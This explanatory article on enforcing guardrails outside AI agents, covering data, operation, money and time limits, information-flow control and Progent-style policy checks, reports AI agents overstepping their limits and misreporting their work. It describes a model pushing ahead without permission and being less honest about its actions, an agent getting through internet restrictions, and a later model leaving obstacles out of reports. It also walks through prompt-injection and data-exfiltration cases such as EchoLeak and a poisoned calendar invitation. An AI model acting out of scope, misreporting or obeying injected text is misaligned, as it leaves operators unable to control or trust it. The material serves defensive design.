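# Guardrails for AI agents: limits on data, actions, money, time, users and risk, and how they combine

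## What guardrails on an AI agent are and where they are enforced

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. A tool is anything another program offers for use, such as a database query, an email account or a payment service. An agent's mistake can directly affect a bank account, while a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it. Developers are connecting models to more and more tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

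A guardrail, or limit, is a rule that restricts what an agent can do. Software outside the model enforces it. The operator (the organisation that sets up the agent and is responsible for it) can limit which data the agent reads, which operations it performs, how much money it commits, and when and for whom it acts. The operator can also require a person's approval for certain actions.

### The agent loop and the places for a check

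The model in an agent produces text and nothing else. Other software turns that text into actions, in a loop:

1. A host program sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a description of every tool on offer.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments (for instance: issue a refund, order 5512, $60).
3. The host program executes the call, using passwords or keys that the operator gave it.
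4. The result goes into the model's context, which is the text the model works from, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model returns an answer in place of a tool call.

A model's proposal has no effect until a program executes it, so the natural place to enforce a limit is between proposal and execution. An enforcement point is where software checks a proposed call before it runs. A policy engine is the program that compares the call with written rules and returns allow or deny. Software can also check a result before it reaches the model, because a model cannot leak a record it never received.

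Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, a security training body, recommended checks in both places in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they want the operator to limit each query to data the user may see, filter the results before they reach the model's context, and check every tool call with a policy engine. This is advice, not experimental evidence, and AWS sells products of this kind, so the recommendation has to rest on its reasoning rather than on who made it.

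An invented but ordinary case helps to test that reasoning. A shop runs a refund agent under these rules:

- The agent reads orders but not card numbers.
- It can look up an order, draft a reply and issue a refund.
- A refund may be at most $200, and all refunds in one day may total at most $2,000.
- It works from 08:00 to 20:00 local time.
- It acts only for the customer in the conversation.
- A refund above $100 needs a staff member's approval.

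Suppose the model mistakenly proposes a $900 refund. If a check blocks the proposal before it reaches the payment service, the shop loses nothing.

### Filters, training and instructions

AWS and other vendors also use the word "guardrail" for content filters, which classify text, usually by estimating how likely it is to contain abuse, personal data or an attack. A content filter may well run outside the model, and Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend one for stripping personal data out of an agent's output. But because it checks wording rather than actions, it would pass a request to refund $900 on order 5512, which a $200 limit on refunds would block.

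Training changes what the model tends to propose. Instruction-hierarchy training, for example, teaches a model to rank the operator's text above the user's, and the user's above any third party's. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training reduces the rate of unauthorised proposals, and they favour using it, but they argue that it cannot enforce limits. A trained model obeys only with some probability, nobody can formally verify its obedience against every hostile input, and training leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to inspect. They add that training optimises a proxy for what the designers wanted, and that models sometimes satisfy the proxy while defeating its purpose. This last reason is weaker than the others, at least for a shop, because it shows that a model's aims can differ from its principal's but not that this happens with refunds.

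The shop should probably also write its six rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. A model that has the rules in its context will waste fewer calls on actions the policy engine refuses. But in the prompt, "never refund more than $200" is only text, alongside the customer's messages, the order notes and the results of earlier calls. It has no mechanical link to the payment service, so it can't block a larger refund. Rittenhouse and Johnson give operators the rule "The model is never the control" and write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

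### The argument for enforcement outside the model

The case for putting limits outside the model rests on three premises:

1. Models sometimes leave the scope that they were told to keep.
2. Text in the material an agent reads can redirect the model.
3. A check outside the model depends neither on the model's obedience nor on the innocence of what it has read.

If all of them hold, a rule that must hold on every call belongs outside the model.

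**Models act outside their scope.** On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Journal's text, the model would push ahead on a task without asking the user for permission, and at times reached for outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. The interview gives no failure rate, so it supports only the claim that a leading model strayed badly enough to help stop a launch.

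Although the straying model never reached customers, the released models have the same fault to a lesser degree. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, reports that the model kept within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it still drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol did. GPT-6.1 then regressed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card (the developer's published safety assessment), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. An operator who relies on the model's restraint, rather than on a fixed limit such as the shop's $200 cap, is therefore relying on something that rose, fell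 and recovered within three months and may change again with the next version.

Jain also gave a reason to doubt that training will simply remove the fault. Developers want a model to stay within scope but also to keep going when a task gets difficult, and these goals conflict. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness". A developer has to choose one balance for all its customers, but a limit outside the model lets each operator decide how much a persistent model can do.

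**Text can redirect the model.** Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in material an agent reads as instructions, against the wishes of the agent's user or operator. For example, a customer might write in an order's delivery notes that head office has approved a full refund on everything in the account. The refund agent has to read orders to do its job, so the model will receive this text. Surapani and colleagues attribute the weakness to models giving all the text in their context much the same authority, whoever wrote it. They class the attack as a "confused deputy" problem, an old one in computer security, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of somebody who has none. On this view, the severity of an attack depends more on how much authority the agent holds when the text arrives than on how clever the text is.

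Defences that work on the text reduce the success rate of injection attacks, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists them significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Surapani and colleagues consider a residual success rate of a few percent acceptable where only the quality of a text is at stake, but unacceptable for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure only illustrates how repeated attempts increase the risk.

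**A check outside the model can block an attack even when no software recognises it as one.** Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the system grants it permission only to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside email address. The model follows this instruction and proposes a query to the personnel system, which the check blocks because that system is outside the granted scope. The model then proposes an email to the outside address, which the check blocks because the user granted no permission to send anything. The check also has a second reason to block both requests, because they derive from a source the system had labelled untrusted.

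The check is independent of the model only if the facts it uses don't come from the model. Surapani and colleagues point out that a rule that depends on the purpose of a request or the sensitivity of a record gives little protection when the model it is meant to control supplies that information. Likewise, to enforce "only for the customer in the conversation", the refund agent's check has to take the customer's identity from the login, not from an argument that the model filled in.

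However, the model still decides what to do within the limits. An $80 refund to a customer whose parcel did arrive breaks none of the shop's rules. To prevent it, the shop needs a better model or better evidence about parcels. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by its models, while Surapani and colleagues treat the model as a first filter and give outside checks the authoritative decision. Each is probably right about its own position, because a developer can improve the model and a shop that rents it mostly cannot. OpenAI also uses outside checks. Before it widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

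### Calls that go around the check

The main objection to these checks is that each one governs only the traffic that passes through it. If the refund agent can also run code, and that code can read a file containing the key to the payment service, the agent can send money without going through the policy engine in the host program. This doesn't require malice, since a persistent model that is refused may try another method that works. Something similar happened at OpenAI in September 2026, when, according to Mint, one of its agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

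Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems in 1975, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies several of them to agents. One of these, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, not only the first. For the shop, this means keeping the payment key where neither the model nor any code it runs can reach it, so that a call that avoids the check has no credentials and fails. OpenAI took a similar approach after its own incident. It resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

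Operators can't find every way around a guardrail, so they also need checks in several places. Zhang and colleagues call this defence in depth, because if one layer fails, another can still stop or detect the intrusion. In OpenAI's case, the network restriction failed, but a separate monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six enforcement points, each with its own blind spot.

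| Enforcement point | Information available there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that take another route avoid it |
| Guard in the software that runs the loop | The task, the current step and earlier calls | Works only within one agent framework |
| Wrapper around a single tool | That tool's arguments | Misses hidden side effects of the tool |
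| Gateway in front of the tools | The operation, the object and the caller's token | May lack the task and the influence of untrusted text |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files, network connections and processes | Cannot tell a proper refund from an improper one |
| The receiving service | The resource and the operation | Often has only the identity of the credential's holder |

A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but it is easier to bypass than a check close to the resource. In the calendar example, a gateway at the email service would have only a valid token and an outside recipient to check, so it could only allow all such emails or refuse them all. The refund agent's daily limit of $2,000 should be enforced at the payment service, because every refund goes through it. The rule about the customer in the conversation depends on information from that conversation,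 so either the host program must enforce it or the host must pass the customer's identity to the payment service in a form the service can verify.

Operators can already buy some of these controls. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform for running agents, and found that every call goes through a permission check on the action and the resource. However, the credential identifies the agent's role and not the person for whom it is acting. Checks inside an official agent's loop also don't cover agents that an employee set up with a shared key and never registered. Surapani and colleagues propose making the official route easier than the unofficial one, which is sensible but hard to guarantee.

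### Default deny and least privilege

Under default deny, the policy engine refuses any action that no rule allows. The alternative is a list of prohibited actions, which goes out of date as new operations are added. Suppose the shop's payment provider adds an operation for issuing store credit. The refund agent could use it immediately under a list of prohibitions, but under default deny it would have to wait until somebody at the shop wrote a rule allowing it. Rittenhouse and Johnson call default deny at the tool call the most critical architectural pattern for agent security, and they name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as two policy engines that can run it at scale. According to Help Net Security, default deny holds up when other defences fail because it keeps working even if the model misbehaves and the prompt carries an attack.

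Default deny does not determine how much the rules should allow. That is the business of least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles: a program gets only the authority its task needs. Zhang and colleagues add that any extra right for a particular action should end with the action. For agents the principle applies at more levels than the list of tools, and Surapani and colleagues name five. In the shop they would look like this:

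- Tool inventory: the model has three tools on offer and no others.
- Invocation: a conversation about a delivery date gives no reason to call the refund tool at all.
- Argument: the call names this order and an amount within the cap.
- Data: the order record comes back without the card number.
- Delegation: if the agent hands the drafting of a reply to a second agent, the second agent does not receive the power to refund.

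Many deployments stop at the inventory. The result is an agent with three tools, each of which can do far too much.

Tight least-privilege rules also block legitimate work. For example, a customer who writes at 20:05 about a lost parcel gets no refund until morning. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to count false refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented, but they note that the field has no agreed way of doing so. Zhang and colleagues draw on another principle from 1975, psychological acceptability, to argue that people tend to disable burdensome security mechanisms or not adopt them at all.

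### Six kinds of limit

The table lists the six kinds of limit, with the refund agent's rules as examples. The last column covers each limit as if it were the shop's only one.

| Limit | Question it answers | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which records and fields can the agent read? | Orders, but not card numbers | What the agent does with the orders it has read |
| Operations | Which tool calls can it make? | Look up an order, draft a reply, issue a refund | The arguments: a permitted refund can go to the wrong order |
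| Money | How much can it commit, at once and in total? | $200 a refund, $2,000 a day | Whether the shop owes the money: ten undeserved refunds of $200 fit the daily total |
| Time | When can it act? | 08:00 to 20:00 local time | Everything the agent does during those hours |
| Users | For whom does it act? | Only the customer in the conversation | Whether that customer's claim is true |
| Risk | Which actions need a person's approval? | Refunds above $100 | Every refund of $100 or less, and how carefully the approver looks |

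This grouping comes from practitioners and is not a standard. Others divide the subject differently, and comparing their groupings with this one shows what the six categories are useful for.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent having more power than it needs. It divides this into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Functionality corresponds to the limit on operations, permissions to the limits on data and users, and autonomy to approval. Money and time have no category of their own, though a spending cap could go under permissions. OWASP's division suits a reviewer looking for faults in an existing agent, but an operator writing the rules needs the finer list, because they could check for "excessive permissions" without thinking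 to set a daily spending total.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts whole systems rather than rules. It has four levels, which it calls scopes:

- No agency: the system reads and recommends but changes nothing.
- Prescribed agency: a person approves every change.
- Supervised agency: a person starts the task and the agent completes it without further approval.
- Full agency: the agent starts its own tasks and runs with little oversight.

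For each level, AWS describes security measures under six headings, including identity, memory and logging. The table above has no equivalent for memory protection or logging because neither blocks a call based on what the agent is allowed to do. Both still matter, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, for example, lists traceability as a requirement.

The refund agent does not fit any single level. It has no agency when it looks up an order, prescribed agency when it handles a $150 refund, and supervised agency when it handles a $60 refund. Huang (2025) makes a related objection in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He argues that the matrix's single scale mixes up what an agent can do to data with how independently it works. An agent that only reads data, but runs around the clock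 on its own initiative, carries quite different risks from one that can write data but needs approval each time. Huang also rejects the label "no agency" for agents that only read, because they still choose which records to query and how to combine them, and can expose private data in the process.

Huang instead rates an agent from 1 to 3 on its ability to read and write and from 1 to 3 on its independence, then multiplies the two ratings to get a risk score from 1 to 9. The refund agent can read and write (3) and needs approval only for its riskier actions (2), so it scores 6, which calls for advanced security capabilities and approval from the organisation's leadership. The score doesn't account for the size of the refund cap, so the agent would still score 6 if its cap were $200,000 instead of $200.

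## Limits on the data an agent can read

A data limit determines which records a tool can return to the model. Even an agent that only reads needs one, since it can repeat a record in a reply, a search query or a shared document. An operator can set the limit at five levels, shown here for the refund agent:

- **Source:** which systems the agent can query. It can query the order database but not the personnel system.
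- **Table:** which collections within a source. It can query orders and deliveries but not supplier contracts.
- **Row:** which records within a table. It gets the orders of the customer in the conversation and nobody else's.
- **Field:** which parts of a record. It gets the price and the delivery status but not the card number.
- **Sensitivity class:** which markings, wherever the data sits. It gets nothing that the shop has marked "confidential", whether in a table, an email or a scanned letter.

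Source limits are the easiest to write but the least precise. For example, an agent limited to the order database could still read every customer's address. Class limits suit documents, which have no rows or fields, but they work only if someone has marked the document with its class and every way of accessing it enforces the marking.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using emails marked confidential, despite a policy that should have excluded them. Microsoft traced the fault to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. In a statement carried by WFMD, it said the user had written the emails. The users therefore probably learned nothing new, but the companies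 had lost a limit they relied on to keep the assistant away from some text that their employees could read.

### Filtering a query before the results reach the model

Suppose customer 311 has logged in and asks the refund agent where her lamp is. A well-placed check handles the query like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call: find orders containing "lamp".
2. The enforcement point takes the customer's number from the login, not from the model.
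3. The policy engine refuses the call if the agent has no permission for that source or table.
4. The enforcement point adds the condition "customer = 311" to the query and asks only for the permitted fields. The database therefore never returns another customer's order or a card number from the payment field.
5. A second check looks for anything the query couldn't exclude, such as a card number that the customer typed into the delivery notes, and removes it.
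6. The host program puts what remains into the model's context.

The condition that limits which rows an agent can read belongs inside the query. If a document search picks the ten best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, the user may get two results or none, even when permitted matches exist further down the list.

### Why an instruction to withhold data is weaker

The alternative is to give the model all the data and tell it what not to disclose. Sometimes an operator has little choice. A personal assistant has to read its owner's calendar to arrange a meeting, but it shouldn't tell the other party about a medical appointment.

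*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) tested how well instructions protect such data. In its simulations, an agent held a person's sensitive records and an outsider tried to obtain them through ordinary conversation, without prompt injection. One existing defence told the model to check who sent each request for information, ask the person concerned for consent, and wait. With this defence, the agent leaked 1.9% and 3.0% of the sensitive items under two attacks that the defence's designers had already considered.

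The researchers then tried three approaches that did not look like requests for information. The first invited the agent to contribute to a shared document. The second asked it to tidy a list, and the entries it kept showed which ones were true. The third put the request in one channel and the disclosure in another. Leakage rose to between 43.8% and 75.6%. The procedure starts only if the model recognises a request for information, and the model has to judge this from text the attacker wrote.

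FlowSeal, the researchers' own defence, puts the check in code outside the model. The code tracks which protected records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the owner has neither approved nor barred the recipient, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation, and labels the text "safe" or "blocked". Leakage under the three new attacks fell to between 0.5% and 2.3%. For the shared-document attack, the result held with three agent models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), all released in 2025. A stronger model might detect more of these attacks without help, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

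FlowSeal still depends on a model's judgement, and paraphrased secrets sometimes get past it. With the separate model replaced by a rule that let everything through, leakage in the shared-document attack was 24.9%. A rule that blocked every unknown recipient cut leakage to 1.3%, but the agent then completed no legitimate tasks. Filtering at retrieval doesn't rely on a model's judgement, so it's the better choice for any record the task doesn't need.

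### Permission to read, to use and to pass on

Operators often treat permission to read data as permission to use it for any purpose and to share it. A refund agent may be allowed to read a customer's address to check where a parcel went, but that doesn't entitle it to use the address to guess her income and decide how generous to be, or to give the address to another customer. Row and field limits control only what the agent can read, not how it uses or shares that data.

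A limit on what data may be used for is called purpose limitation. It is hard to enforce because a read for a good purpose looks the same as a read for a bad one. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test for "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. It defines an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task would succeed without it. One skill, meant to chart a user's working hours from local records, also told the agent to collect the user's command history and send data to an outside recipient. Wu and colleagues confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or just under 10%.

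Somebody, or some program, has to work out the agent's purpose from the user's request, which is difficult because the next request may change it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a phone app, whose developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. If a user first asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it, the second task needs different permissions. By then, text from the issue may already be in the context and could influence a model that is choosing those permissions. Clearing the context is secure but throws away useful work.

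A shop that uses an agent for only a few purposes can avoid most of this. It can write one data scope for refunds and another for delivery questions, and have the host program choose between them when the customer picks a topic from a menu. A general-purpose assistant can't rely on this method because its users don't pick from a fixed list of topics.

### EchoLeak: permitted reads and a forbidden disclosure

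*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written for the security firm Aim Labs, disclosed a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which lacked a limit on passing data on. An outsider could email an employee instructions hidden in ordinary business language. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could fetch that email along with internal documents. The model would then follow the instructions and put confidential details in a link inside its answer. The employee's software contacted the linked address automatically, so the details left the company without the employee clicking anything.

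*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot could read the same emails and files as the employee. Each read was therefore within the employee's permissions, and a row limit based on those permissions would have allowed it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before it was publicly disclosed in June. No customers are known to have been affected by its exploitation.

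Two limits could have stopped the leak. The first is a narrower data scope that keeps external emails out of any search that also returns internal documents. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating content by origin in this way, and mention reports that Microsoft's patches added an option to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. But with this limit, an employee can no longer ask Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the contract.

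The second is a limit on where the details can go. Microsoft had controls for this, including a filter that removed outside links and a list of approved web domains, but the researchers found a way around each. These controls checked a link's form and destination but didn't account for the text it contained from a confidential document, which made the link dangerous.

### Information-flow control

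Information-flow control makes that fact available to the check. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and reads the label before the data goes anywhere. Dorothy Denning set out the theory in 1976.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a version for agents at Microsoft, called FIDES. A label in FIDES has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether the data comes from a trusted source. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

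readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z counts as trusted only if both x and y do. Before a tool call runs, a policy engine applies one or both of two rules, depending on the tool:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, can go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- A message can go out only if every recipient is among the permitted readers of its contents.

Applied naively, the first rule would stop an agent from acting after it read a single untrusted email, because everything the model wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore splits the work between two models, as does CaMeL, a similar design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. A planning model receives the user's request, with placeholders in place of untrusted content. A quarantined model, which has no tools, works on the content itself.

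Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner calls the email tool and gets back a placeholder. It has the quarantined model summarise the emails the placeholder stands for, gets back a second placeholder for the summary, and has the summary sent to the colleague. An instruction hidden in one of the emails could spoil the summary but couldn't change the recipient, because the planner never sees the instruction.

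CaMeL and FIDES differ when the next step depends on what an email contains. In CaMeL, a plan can't depend on results the agent obtains along the way (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). CaMeL's labels record which sources influenced a value and which components may read it (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). In FIDES, the planner can open a placeholder, but the context then takes on the label of the contents, which restricts later actions. The planner can also ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email requests a meeting. The answer is one bit, too little to carry an attacker's instructions, so an operator may choose to let the planner act on it.

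The recipient rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but only if it had been applied to the agent's replies to the user, because that is how the data left. In its standard set-up, FIDES checks tool calls and treats replies as harmless. Costa and colleagues note that an operator can also check replies where they aren't harmless. A company whose software loads links automatically would have to do so.

### How well the labels work

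Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with planted attacks. Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules switched on, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The rules alone were enough for security on this test, and the placeholders mainly recovered lost usefulness. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

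| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse in travel because the rules there blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from about 8 percentage points to 16.

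The zero may not hold in practice, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. An operator doesn't have such a list, and an attack can pass every rule through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The benchmark may also be too easy by now. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer system on the Slack tasks. Every model in both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with the rules off, so the test can't show what the rules add.

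### Three hard cases

An agent that reports only averages can still reveal individual data. Suppose a personnel agent can report the average salary of a team but not individual salaries. If a manager asks for the average of a team with one member, the answer is that person's salary. A minimum group size of five blocks this query, but the manager can still work out a salary from two permitted averages. If a team of six averages £50,000 and the remaining five average £48,000 after one person resigns, the person who left earned 6 × £50,000 − 5 × £48,000 = £60,000. To prevent this, the service has to record the averages it releases and compare each new query with them.

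Labels protect individual salaries here, but they also block useful averages. An average inherits the restrictions on every salary in it, so the manager couldn't see even the average for a company of 5,000. To allow that, somebody has to write an exception that relaxes the label (called declassification) and include the group-size rule in it. Labels also miss some inferences. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES controls direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an agent opens a disciplinary form after reading a file, anybody who can see the form learns something about the file.

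Ana, Ben and Chloe can read a restructuring plan, while Ben, Chloe and Dev can read a budget. Ben asks the agent for a summary of both. By the intersection rule, the summary can go only to Ben and Chloe, who can read both documents. If Ben tries to post it in a channel that includes Ana, the check should block the post.

That's the right result for a summary that mixes the two documents, but the rule gives the same result even when every sentence comes from the plan. With ten documents, the intersection may contain only Ben. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "label creep" and warns that it can make agents unusable without safe rules for relaxing labels. Costa and colleagues describe one remedy, which they did not test, of finding out which documents influenced the answer and generating it again from those alone. Ben could also ask for a separate summary of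 each document.

**Data kept in memory from an earlier session.** An agent's memory is text that the host program saves in one session and adds to the model's context in a later one. Suppose an assistant reads a project file for an employee and saves the note "launch moved to March". The employee later leaves the project and loses access to the file, then asks the assistant about the launch. The row limit on the file still works, but it doesn't cover the note, which is stored elsewhere, so the assistant could still answer from it.

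The note should therefore keep the file's label, and the check should compare that label with the employee's permissions on Thursday, not those he had on Monday. In the model behind FIDES, anything a tool writes to storage takes on the labels of the data it came from, so the same principle applies to memory if the store keeps labels between sessions and updates them when permissions change. Purpose needs a separate check, because a fact that a user shared for one task may be inappropriate to use in another. CIMemories, a benchmark that Shim and colleagues mention, tests how agents reuse stored personal facts across contexts. The refund agent can avoid the problem by not storing orders, since it can look each one up again under the current rules. Any memory it does keep must be separate for each customer.

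### Does narrow data scope make agents less useful?

Christodorescu and colleagues accept that least privilege can make an agent worse at its task. The measured drop in performance depends heavily on the kind of limit.

Removing access that a task doesn't need seems to interfere little with the agent's work. When Wu and colleagues constrained the excessive actions they had found in skills, the number of such actions fell by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task in the evaluation. The method partly explains this result, since it targets actions that were unauthorised or that the task didn't need, but the result still shows that there was a lot to remove.

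Information-flow control reduces task completion more. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, put the reduction at up to 30% in earlier AgentDojo tests. They argue, however, that those tests compared the agents unfairly. A task counted as failed when a rule blocked the protected agent, while the unprotected agent could take any action without asking. In practice, a careful operator would make the unprotected agent ask a person before every consequential action.

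The ranking reverses when only tasks completed without approval are counted. With o3-mini, a model from early 2025, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks this way, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version that gives the planner information about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%. This comparison is fairer than the old one for operators who would otherwise require all those approvals, but the older figures are still the relevant ones for operators who would let the agent run unsupervised.

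FlowSeal's headline result also needs care, because it comes from tasks that didn't require any sensitive data. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of these legitimate tasks, against 75.9% for the most useful of the instruction-based defences, and took 37% longer per run than an agent with no defence. Shim and colleagues also ran cases in which sharing the data was the right outcome and the person concerned would have agreed if asked. FlowSeal was a poor assistant in these cases, despite its security, because it disclosed only 32.7% of the items. Agents under three versions of the consent procedure disclosed 61.0% to 66.6%, mainly because they asked for consent more often.

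None of these experiments measures row and field filters on their own, so it is less certain how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. The reduction should be small where the operator knows in advance what the task needs, because the agent can do without the rest, as the refund agent does without card numbers. The objection is much stronger for an assistant that has to act on emails from strangers, or whose job is to share private information with the right people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding information-flow labels on top of least-privilege access. Filtering first also makes sense for keeping the agent useful, because the labels on records it never receives can't restrict it later.

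## Limits on the operations an agent can perform

An agent that receives only the records it needs can still misuse its tools. An operation limit determines which tool calls the agent can make. The operator can limit which tools the host program describes to the model, which of those tools the enforcement point will run at each stage of the task, and which arguments a permitted call can contain. A tool allowlist names the tools an agent can see or call but doesn't limit their arguments.

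Agents can often perform far more operations than a task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code in projects called repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. A fixed limit is therefore likely to be too wide for the first task or too narrow for the second.

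### Reading, proposing and changing

Before writing an allowlist, an operator needs to know what each operation can do and whether anybody can undo it.

| Class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Changes nothing | Look up an order |
| Proposing | Produces something that has no effect until somebody acts on it | Draft a reply |
| Reversible change | Alters a system in a way the operator can undo | Move a file to another folder |
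| Irreversible change | Has an effect the operator can't reliably take back | Send an email or a payment |

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three tiers and put drafts and reversible changes together in the middle one. Two people separately assigned the tools in their test to these tiers. They disagreed, among other things, about whether creating a draft is as harmless as reading, and whether moving a calendar event belongs in the highest tier, since the event might be a legal deadline. They settled each disagreement by choosing the higher tier, because a label that is too high only adds a check, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

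Cloud platforms classify their operations, but mostly by the type of access they require. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS, for example, sorts actions into listing, reading, tagging, writing and managing permissions. These classes don't show whether an action can be reversed, because correcting a record and deleting it both count as writing. Reversibility also depends on the circumstances. A deletion can be undone only while a backup exists, and moving a meeting back to its old time doesn't help the people who missed it.

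### How Progent checks a call

Progent is a system that checks every tool call against written rules, including rules about arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe it, and the account here follows their revised version of May 2026. A rule has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. For the refund agent, an operator could write:

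`allow issue_refund when { order == 5512 and amount <= 200 }, fallback: return a message`

Conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, check the length of a list or match text against a pattern. When the model proposes a call, Progent does the following:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the forbid rules first. If the conditions of one are met, Progent blocks the call and carries out that rule's fallback.
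3. It then tests the allow rules. If the conditions of one are met, the call runs unchanged.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

These four steps don't use a model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. A fallback can end the agent's run, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the model. In their tests, Shi and colleagues used a message that gave the reason for the refusal and told the model to try other tools or arguments and continue with the user's task. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can therefore still finish that task.

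### Rules that change with the task

Nobody can write separate rules by hand for every request to a general assistant, so Progent has a language model write them. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a rule that allows only a search for that email.
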